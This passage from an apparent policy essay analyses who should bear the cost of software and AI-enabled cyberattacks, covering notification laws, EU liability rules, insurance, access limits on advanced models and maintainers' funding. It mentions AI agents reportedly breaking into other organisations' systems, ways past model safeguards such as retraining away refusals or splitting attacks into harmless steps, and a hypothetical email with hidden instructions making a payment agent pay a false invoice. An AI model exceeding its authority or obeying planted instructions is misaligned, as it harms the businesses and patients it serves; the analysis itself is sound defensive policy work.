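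One reason to doubt the estimate is that it measures the change in all reported identity theft, whatever the cause. Surveys at the time traced between 12% and 35% of cases to companies, so thefts that began with companies would have had to fall by between a sixth and a half for the total to fall by 5.7%. Notification letters seem unlikely to have caused so large a drop, since fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. The effect was also clearest about a year after a law came into force and then faded, and stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

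Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, looked at what the laws actually require. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" comparison, a weighted mix of states without the provision whose earlier complaint rates had followed the same path. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect:

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
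| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Company must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Telling a regulator or a credit agency seems to help more than telling the public alone, probably because these organizations have staff who can act on it. The increase in the last row is odd. More letters might prompt more complaints, though Kesari finds little evidence of this. People who get many letters about harmless breaches may also stop reading them. The averages hide large differences between states, and the method can't easily separate the effects of provisions that a state adopted together.

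The evidence that companies improved their security is weaker. Comparisons of breaches before and after disclosure laws passed found no fall in their number or size. But the laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so a steady count could hide an improvement.

### Customers who kept shopping

Supporters of notification laws expected customers to punish careless companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* using Home Depot, a home improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They reasoned that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to shop, so they compared debit card sales at 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main rival, within three miles with sales at 114 stores that didn't. The data covered 20 weeks around the announcement.

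The study found no drop in sales at the stores with a nearby rival. The sales estimate is imprecise and consistent with a fall of up to about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Any punishment by customers was therefore probably small, at least in the first 11 weeks.

The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of over 47 million customer records, or less than $4 per record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. Officials can impose larger costs on a breached company than shoppers do. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, reports that the credit bureau Equifax paid $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements after its breach and had to spend at least $1 billion on better security. The people whose records Equifax lost had little business to take elsewhere, because its paying customers are mostly lenders.

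### Deadlines for publishing flaws

A software maker that is slow to repair a flaw leaves its customers exposed at little cost to itself. The person who found the flaw can raise that cost by threatening to publish it.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publicly disclosing a vulnerability made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, customers would wait 100 days on average, and disclosure would cut the wait to about 40. Open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors.

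Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. Before it set deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. Schoen (2022) reports that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 in three years.

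The deadline can't explain all of that. Schoen warns that the numbers are small and that the team's choice of targets changes from year to year. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so flaws found by less famous researchers may have waited longer.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw also puts users at risk. Project Zero argues that the added risk is small, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of effort. That argument is weaker now that AI models can build exploits for a few thousand dollars. Surnow cites an estimate that the time between a flaw's publication and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

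A deadline for the vendor also doesn't shorten the delays that come after it releases a fix. In Schoen's figures, fixes for WebKit, the engine inside Apple's browser, appeared in public code after 12 days on average and reached users 61 days later, and anyone could study them in the meantime. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details. Companies that build on that product can then prepare for an update. The appointment-software company, for example, would know to expect a new version of its scanning package.

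### Europe's new product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. It applies however the software is supplied, including over the internet. A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed to include that day. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially, which is more likely with software than with a simple appliance (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Each member state must write the directive into its own law by the same date. If a country is late, victims generally can't rely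 on the directive against a private company, so the old national rules continue until the country passes its new law.

Several provisions of the directive shift costs towards software makers. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect full compensation from either one, and the companies divide the cost between themselves. A maker whose defect let a hacker in can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. A company can also be liable years after the sale if it fails to supply necessary security updates. Contracts can't exclude this liability, so a cap like the $100 in Anthropic's consumer terms would not defeat a claim under the directive. Courts can also order companies to hand over evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Hilbert proposes something similar for AI.

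However, only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. If an attacker wipes the dental practice's records, the practice has no claim because it is a business. If the attacker copies the records instead, the leak alone gives the patients no claim either, so they have to turn to data protection law. The directive therefore doesn't cover extortion, stolen secrets or lost business, which account for much of the cost of cybercrime.

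Liability also depends on how AI was used in the product. A company that supplies a model running inside the dental software may be liable as the maker of a component, but a company whose coding tool wrote some of the code probably isn't, because the tool is not part of the finished product. In the second case, the appointment company would face the patients' claims alone.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) works through regulators and fines instead of compensation. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates,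 normally for at least five years. Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) gives the maximum fine as €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The act could also reduce the maintainers' backlog. A company that builds an open-source package into its product will have to check the package, report any flaw it finds to the maintainer and share any fix it writes. At present a company can keep its fix private, leaving the volunteers to write their own. However, software that customers use only through a web browser mostly falls outside the act, so an appointment company that hosts everything itself may avoid these duties while remaining liable under the directive.

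Both laws treat small and unpaid developers differently from large sellers:

| Party | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells software or AI systems | Strict liability for the listed damages | All duties, with fines |
| Small company that sells software | The same, though a business customer can agree not to reclaim damages from it | Same duties with simpler paperwork, and no fine for missing the 24-hour warning |
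| Volunteer who publishes code non-commercially | Exempt | Exempt |
| Foundation that supports open-source projects for commercial use | Exempt for non-commercial software | Light duties and no fines |
| Registry that only hosts packages | Liable only in limited cases | Hosting alone creates no duties |

Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* sets out the duties of open-source foundations, which include a written security policy that helps developers handle flaws. A company that builds a volunteer's defective package into a product is liable for the defect, which puts the cost on the party that earns money from the package. The volunteer is rarely the cheapest cost avoider, since someone with no budget can't buy much prevention.

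In 2022 the European Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone who suffers a purely financial loss, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, must therefore rely on national law and prove fault without that help.

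### American lawsuits

The United States has no comparable law for software, and companies have mostly relied on contracts to limit what they owe customers. The best-known test involved SolarWinds, which made a network management program used by thousands of companies and government agencies. In 2020 attackers hid code in one of the program's updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

Surnow gives SolarWinds as an example of a supplier that was not held liable. In the main government case, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its head of security in 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. Neither case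 decided whether a software company owes its customers a secure product.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines says the failure cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. Such limits often don't apply to gross negligence, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue that claim. Small businesses, such as dental practices, usually can't afford a case like this.

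Suits against AI developers have mostly concerned physical and psychological harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later settled, which set no precedent and left open the wider question of developers' liability. Surnow adds that Anthropic faced no legal consequences after hackers used its Claude model for espionage in 2025. She suspects that liability for misuse will depend on whether the law specifies who may have access to a model, as with American gun makers, who are mostly immune but can be liable if they knowingly break sales rules.

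Some newer cases have no outside hacker to blame. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company from arguing in its defence that the AI acted on its own. Colorado has passed a law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

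On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. Under that law, private plaintiffs can win an order to stop a practice or recover money they paid, but they cannot win damages. The case could therefore prevent some harm, but it would not compensate victims of cyberattacks.

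### What insurers ask for

Insurance encourages care when careful customers pay lower premiums. In the earlier example, the dental practice wouldn't spend $2,000 a year on a login check that stops 80% of break-ins, because most of the possible $300,000 loss would fall on its patients.

Suppose patients could claim their losses and the practice insured against the whole $300,000. With a 1% chance of a break-in each year, and ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $3,000 without the check and $600 with it. The practice would install the check because spending $2,000 on it would save $2,400 in premiums.

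After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, cyber insurers began to insist on multi-factor login, tested backups and software that detects intruders. The measured benefit of multi-factor login depends on whether researchers count compromised accounts or attacks on whole companies. Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) found that it cut the risk of a compromised account by over 99%. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared insurance questionnaires with claims and found a much smaller benefit for companies. Those that used multi-factor login everywhere were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a reduction of under 30%. Attackers who can't log in can still use unpatched flaws, and companies that patched serious flaws within seven days halved their risk.

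The Marsh McLennan figures come from companies that chose their own precautions, and careful companies differ in other ways too. Insurers' results are even harder to interpret. American cyber insurers paid out about two-thirds of their premiums in 2021 and about 45% in 2022. Either the new requirements or rising prices could explain the drop. Prices rose 130% in a year, according to Marsh's figures for late 2021. If claims had stayed the same and premium income had grown by half, the share paid out would have fallen from 66% to 44% with no improvement in security.

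Insurers also often learn only after an attack whether a customer did what it promised. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found that only the company's firewall was protected this way. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy, which saved Travelers money, but the check came too late to prevent the attack. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems from the internet and warn them about weaknesses before a loss.

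A fault that hits many customers at once is the hardest risk to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $1 million a year and almost never more than $1.3 million. If all the firms depend on the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer pays $100 million in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the other years.

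After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Merck's insurers refused to pay $1.4 billion in claims, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the next year. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, now requires its cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Meanwhile, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors with insurers at Lloyd's. Buyers of such cover usually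 have to let someone test the system first, which could encourage care if the premium depends on the result. But firms bear any risk their policies exclude, and a small deployer may not notice the new clause until it makes a claim.

### Small developers

Many developers fear that liability would ruin small companies and hobbyists. The European exemptions largely protect hobbyists, since neither law applies to someone who gives code away outside any business. Small companies get much less protection, and a two-person firm that sells an app faces the same strict liability as Microsoft. A business customer can waive its right to reclaim damages from a small firm, but the firm has to persuade the customer to agree.

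Past claims suggest that lawsuits would be rare. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old product liability rules found at least 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, fewer than 50 a year across the Union. Those rules mostly concerned physical goods and were harder for victims to use, so claims over software could be more common.

Compliance may be the heavier burden, because much of its cost is fixed. When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, it estimated total compliance costs at up to €29 billion for an industry with a turnover of €1,485 billion, or about 2%. But the percentage can vary widely with a firm's size. If the paperwork and testing for one product cost €50,000, a firm with sales of €50 million would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and a firm with sales of €500,000 would spend 10%.

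The GDPR, Europe's 2018 privacy law, shows that such costs can drive developers out. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on collecting data that users would rather have kept private. But the fall in new apps suggests that some useful ones were never written, a loss that a count of lawsuits would not include.

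If a rule exempts a five-person software company from paying for a flaw, the loss may fall on a customer just as small, such as a dental practice. Surnow expects small and medium-sized firms to suffer most from AI-driven attacks, because they can't afford the best defences and often can't get the best models.

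## Dividing the cost among model providers, registries, deployers and users

If neither a small software company nor its small customers can afford a loss, another party in the chain from model provider to user may be better placed to prevent it. Each party can prevent some harm, but their costs differ widely, and the party with the lowest cost may still not have the money to act.

### Providers: checks, refusals and a short list

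A model provider can refuse to help with attacks, check who its customers are, and limit its strongest models to people it trusts. These measures also affect defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most security work for that reason.

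Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale. In April 2026 it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and in June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose these partners because, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours widely used software over programs that companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, so if the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were about one in a thousand of them.

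In October Anthropic opened access to more defenders, in three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants must do:

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of the work and, for organisations, secure logins | Two days |
| Red Team (authorised attacks on a client's or the applicant's own systems) | Organisations | Stricter controls, background checks and proof of competence | Two weeks, currently longer |
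| Specialized (tests of systems such as power grids) | Organisations | All of that, plus authority to test such systems | None, and the US government takes part |

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Every applicant needs a paid account, and most must let Anthropic keep records of their use. If 200,000 applicants each spent five hours on these requirements at $50 an hour, the defenders' time would be worth $50 million, an expense that attackers who run a model on their own machines would avoid.

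Surnow points out that limiting access also shrinks Anthropic's market, so the provider loses sales too. She wants the US government to settle whether providers are liable for what customers do with their models. She expects small firms to suffer most from AI-driven attacks. They may lack both the staff to run the best models and permission to use them, so security could become another barrier to competing with large companies. She expects foreign firms to lose heavily too, because their access depends on decisions in Washington. She wrote before the October change, which lets a two-person company or a volunteer maintainer apply for the lowest tier. The change eases the permission problem but doesn't help firms that lack staff.

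### The export ban of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security staff at allied organisations. The legal publication Lawfare says the department can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

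A rule aimed at foreigners also kept Anthropic's new models from American defenders for about two weeks. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it cut everyone off, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Some of the costs may last longer. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues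 that the episode turned a voluntary testing scheme into de facto licensing.

Identity checks could make a future ban narrower, because a provider that knew its users' nationalities could cut off only foreigners. American defenders would keep their access, but foreign defenders, such as a hospital in Norway, would still lose it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Attackers may not need the restricted models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds weaknesses in each of the usual safeguards. A model trained without exploits can still reason about code. An attacker who has a copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps, and access rules stop working once a model leaks or someone publishes an equally capable one.

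They conclude that restricting offensive AI capabilities weakens defence. Companies have long paid testers to attack their own systems, because a successful attack shows which flaws matter, and AI developers who avoid anything offensive deny defenders an automated version of this testing. Some support for this comes from Surnow, who reports that prominent security researchers consider the public models nearly useless for their work because of the safeguards. She also cites reports of unauthorised use of Mythos. The operator who broke into 395 organisations in August used a cheap open-weight model that no provider could withdraw.

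But Zhuo and colleagues would also restrict access. They would confine attack agents to audited test networks and use what the agents learn to train tools that can only defend. Their disagreement with Anthropic is therefore mostly about how many defenders get access, and how soon.

The break-even formulas show why that matters. In the earlier example, an attacker needed a flawed contract holding $6,000 and a bounty hunter one holding $60,000. Suppose refusals push the attacker to a weaker model that costs three times as much per scan:

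| Who loses the strong model | Attacker breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6,000 | $60,000 | 10 times |
| Both | $18,000 | $180,000 | 10 times |
| Only the attacker | $18,000 | $60,000 | 3.3 times |

Refusing everyone makes attacks less profitable but leaves many more flaws that no honest researcher can afford to look for. Effective vetting narrows the gap between attackers and defenders until attackers get a free model as good as the restricted one. In June 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

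The National Academies argue that limits on access can at best buy time, and that long-term security depends more on resilience. Some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Yet when Anthropic (2026) announced new help for defenders in October, it conceded that the early-access programme had not reduced cyber risk enough. Extra time protects people only if somebody uses it to fix flaws, and by the end of November maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

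### Registries: able to act once for everyone

A registry that blocks an invented package name or removes a malicious skill protects everyone who installs from it. Churilov's search for invented names cost about $1,160. Screening skills costs more because people have to sort out the false alarms. Calabresi's principle would still make the registry responsible for these harms, since nobody else can prevent them as cheaply. However, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on a registry that only hosts packages.

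Without the exemption, one large court award could close PyPI, which belongs to a non-profit foundation and has no fees it could raise to cover the award. A registry that feared such awards would also block too many honest authors.

However, the registry could do the checking while the companies that profit from its packages pay for it. Some registries also have wealthy owners. npm belongs to GitHub, which is part of Microsoft, so a rule that exempts every registry because some are charities would exempt Microsoft too.

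### Deployers: whoever sets the permissions

A deployer decides what its AI agent may read, change and spend. The deployer also earns money from the agent, so it can include the cost of safeguards in its price. Choi argues that deployers should limit each agent to the data its task requires.

*Delegation Rights* describes what such limits could look like. Permission to compare products shouldn't include permission to buy them, and permission to summarise messages shouldn't include permission to send any. Irreversible payments, changes to security settings and the deletion of important data would each need a separate confirmation. These limits add little work when the risky action is rare. If a dental practice adds three new suppliers a year, confirming each one takes a few minutes. They add far more when the risky action is the agent's whole job, such as answering patients' emails.

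Companies that suffer a breach already face lawsuits. Several government bodies sued Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, for failing to protect people's data after a ransomware attack. Surnow supports such liability for negligence but considers it unfair to a company that took reasonable care and whose software supplier was at fault. Like its customers, a deployer can't inspect a model, and the provider's terms usually prevent the deployer from recovering the loss.

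One way to decide whether the deployer or the provider should bear the cost is to ask whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. If an agent could pay strangers but didn't need to, the deployer chose that risk. If the agent leaked a patient's details while doing its required task with only the data it needed, the deployer had few ways to prevent it, and the provider is the better party to pursue.

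### Users: the party with the least information

The dental practice can keep the agent's access to a minimum, heed warnings and read the reports it receives. It can't check what comes from further up the supply chain, yet the contracts Treude examined shift responsibility towards it.

*Delegation Rights* would hold account holders responsible only for their own misconduct, including giving fraudulent instructions and knowingly overriding a required warning. Users would also get a log of what the agent did and under whose authority, and a way to end its access without closing the account. Without the log, the practice may be unable to show that text the agent read weeks earlier caused the harm.

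Users who expect compensation may become careless, and an exception for ignored warnings, like the one in Britain's refund rule, can be hard to apply. If the agent asks for confirmation forty times a day, staff will approve everything without reading it, and their approval won't show whether they were careful. Protecting users therefore probably means accepting some carelessness, but that does less harm than asking 2,000 practices to check work that one company could check for them.

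### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to check model providers against a heightened standard of care. A provider that chose to join and met the standard would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm from customers' misuse of its models. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, would still apply.

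Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. Competing private bodies could try different methods, and they would examine the whole company rather than each model, because models change almost every week.

Competition among certifiers has a poor record in security. Under the Common Criteria, for example, vendors shopped around for lenient evaluators. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, but how well they would work depends on whether officials are willing to shut down a lenient certifier that the industry likes.

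The protection also removes any reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model causes an expected loss of 100. Meeting the standard costs the provider 5 and prevents 80. A further measure costs 3 and prevents 10 of the remaining 20. What the provider does depends on the share of losses that victims can recover from it in court:

| Share victims can recover | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
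|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Does nothing | Doesn't join, does nothing |
| 5% to 6.25% | Does nothing | Joins and meets the standard |
| 6.25% to 30% | Meets the standard anyway | Joins and meets the standard, but victims lose their claims |
| Above 30% | Meets the standard and takes the further measure | Joins and meets the standard only |

The scheme improves safety only under a narrow range of conditions. A provider that fears one ruinous lawsuit would join sooner than the table suggests, and certifiers could raise the standard to include the further measure. But a voluntary scheme needs a real threat of liability to work, and it is unclear whether American law currently provides one. When that threat is strong, the scheme gives up more in return for providers' participation.

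### Duties that follow control

*Delegation Rights* proposes a different kind of certification, for agents. A certified agent would have a protected right to work inside its user's accounts, so a shop or bank couldn't turn it away just because it is automated. To be certified, it would have to show that the user had authorised it and could withdraw permission, that it took only the data it needed, and that it kept logs.

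If something went wrong, the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control that risk would be responsible, including the certifier if its review was corrupt or grossly negligent. Common Criteria evaluators had no comparable reason to be strict.

The paper favours independent certifiers under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it judges, because the platform could use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival. Its simulations provide little evidence about security. In a hypothetical market modelled on online shopping, lower risk contributes $0.05 billion a year, while greater company investment in agents contributes $3.73 billion. These figures illustrate the model and don't estimate any real market.

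### Paying maintainers

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists $2.5 million for OpenSSF and a related project, Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic therefore offered up to 25 times as much for finding vulnerabilities as it gave in cash to the people who had to deal with the results. It has since added free scans that also propose patches and a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

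The missing labour may not be very expensive. About 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no confirmed patch at the end of November. If each took ten hours to check, repair and release, at $50 an hour, the whole backlog would cost $2.2 million, which is small compared with what companies spend on finding flaws. Money alone wouldn't clear it quickly, though, because volunteers with full-time jobs lack the spare hours and newcomers must learn the code first.

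Companies don't pay to keep open-source packages safe because each would rather another company did. Suppose keeping a package safe costs $10,000 a year and saves each of 1,000 companies $100. Together they would save $100,000, but none will spend $10,000 to save $100. A compulsory fee of $10 each would cover the cost. This is the reasoning behind calls, such as the essay *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, to replace voluntary schemes.

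Like a compensation fund with a flat charge, a levy rewards nobody for taking care, and somebody has to decide which projects deserve the money. Paying projects by number of downloads would favour popular packages and could tempt people to inflate their figures. A levy makes most sense for work that benefits everyone and that no lawsuit will fund, such as checking reports or searching for invented names.

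### Security as a service

Surnow suggests that AI companies, or third parties they trust, could scan small and foreign firms' networks with the best models without giving those firms direct access. Anthropic's rules now allow something similar. An approved security company can use the models for its customers, as long as its own staff review the results and the customers never use the models themselves.

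One example suggests this could be affordable. The consulting firm Booz Allen told Anthropic that a single analyst using Mythos had reviewed eight working systems in twelve days. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, that is $9,600, or $1,200 per system, excluding model fees and repairs. Both companies sell these services.

Scanning services may be better sold to software vendors than to small users. A dental practice that paid $1,200 to have its appointment software scanned would receive a list of flaws it couldn't repair. If the appointment company bought the same scan, it would cost 60 cents for each of its 2,000 customers, and the company could fix the flaws. The scanning firm also becomes a target, since a thief who broke into it could reach all its clients. It could reduce that risk by working on copies of the code instead of live networks.

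### One invented name and one hijacked agent

In one hypothetical case, several AI models recommend the same nonexistent package, and an attacker registers its name. In the other, the appointment company adds an agent that reads each practice's email and pays its suppliers, and an email with hidden instructions makes the agent pay a false invoice. If this happens to one practice in a hundred each year and costs $5,000 each time, the 2,000 practices lose $100,000 a year. For comparison, suppose the invented package also causes an expected loss of $100,000 a year, though nobody has yet reported a victim of such a package.

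The precautions have invented costs and effects, in thousands of dollars a year:

| Who acts | Invented package: care | Loss left | Total | Hijacked agent: care | Loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Provider | 5 | 80 | 85 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Registry | 10 | 20 | 30 | Can't help | 100 | 100 |
| Deployers | 200 | 40 | 240 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Users | Can't help | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |

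In the package case, the model provider looks up package names, the registry reserves them, and 1,000 software companies each spend $200 a year on a waiting period. In the agent case, the model provider trains the model to resist hidden instructions, the appointment company blocks payments to new suppliers until someone confirms them, and each practice spends ten hours a year checking payments by hand.

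The registry should deal with the invented package name, and the appointment company should deal with the agent. Once they have done so, adding the provider's precaution isn't worthwhile in either case, because it would cost 5 to save 4 with the package and 10 to save 5 with the agent.

The two cases also need different ways of paying. The appointment company can recover its $20,000 by charging each practice $10 more a year, and each practice saves $45 in expected losses. Liability should work here, because the bank's records show the payment and the agent's log can show which email prompted it. A company that expects to have to refund its customers will build the confirmation step.

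A lawsuit over the package is much less likely to succeed, because victims can seldom trace the name to a model, and the registry has no customers to charge. If five providers shared the loss equally, reserving the names would save each of them $16,000, so any one of them would gain even by paying the registry's whole $10,000 bill. Because providers face little threat of having to bear the loss, a levy or an agreement to pay $2,000 each is a more realistic way to fund the reservations.

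The four proposals fare differently too:

| Proposal | Invented package | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certification in return for protection from lawsuits | The protection doesn't apply, since the programmer misuses nothing | The standard could require resistance to hidden instructions |
| Duties that follow control | Points to the registry, which the paper's list of parties leaves out | Makes the agent's seller pay if it exceeded its authority |
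| Funding for maintainers and registries | Pays for the search for invented names | No effect |
| Security service for small firms | Might find the package after it has done its damage | Could test whether the agent is able to pay strangers |

Who should bear the loss in the agent case depends on the facts. If the hidden instructions had arrived in a skill from a public registry, that registry's screening would matter again. If the practice had set up a general-purpose agent on its own, it would be both deployer and user, and a rule that charged the deployer would leave it with the whole loss. The company that made the agent could then prevent the theft more cheaply than the practice could, by selling the agent with payments to strangers switched off.
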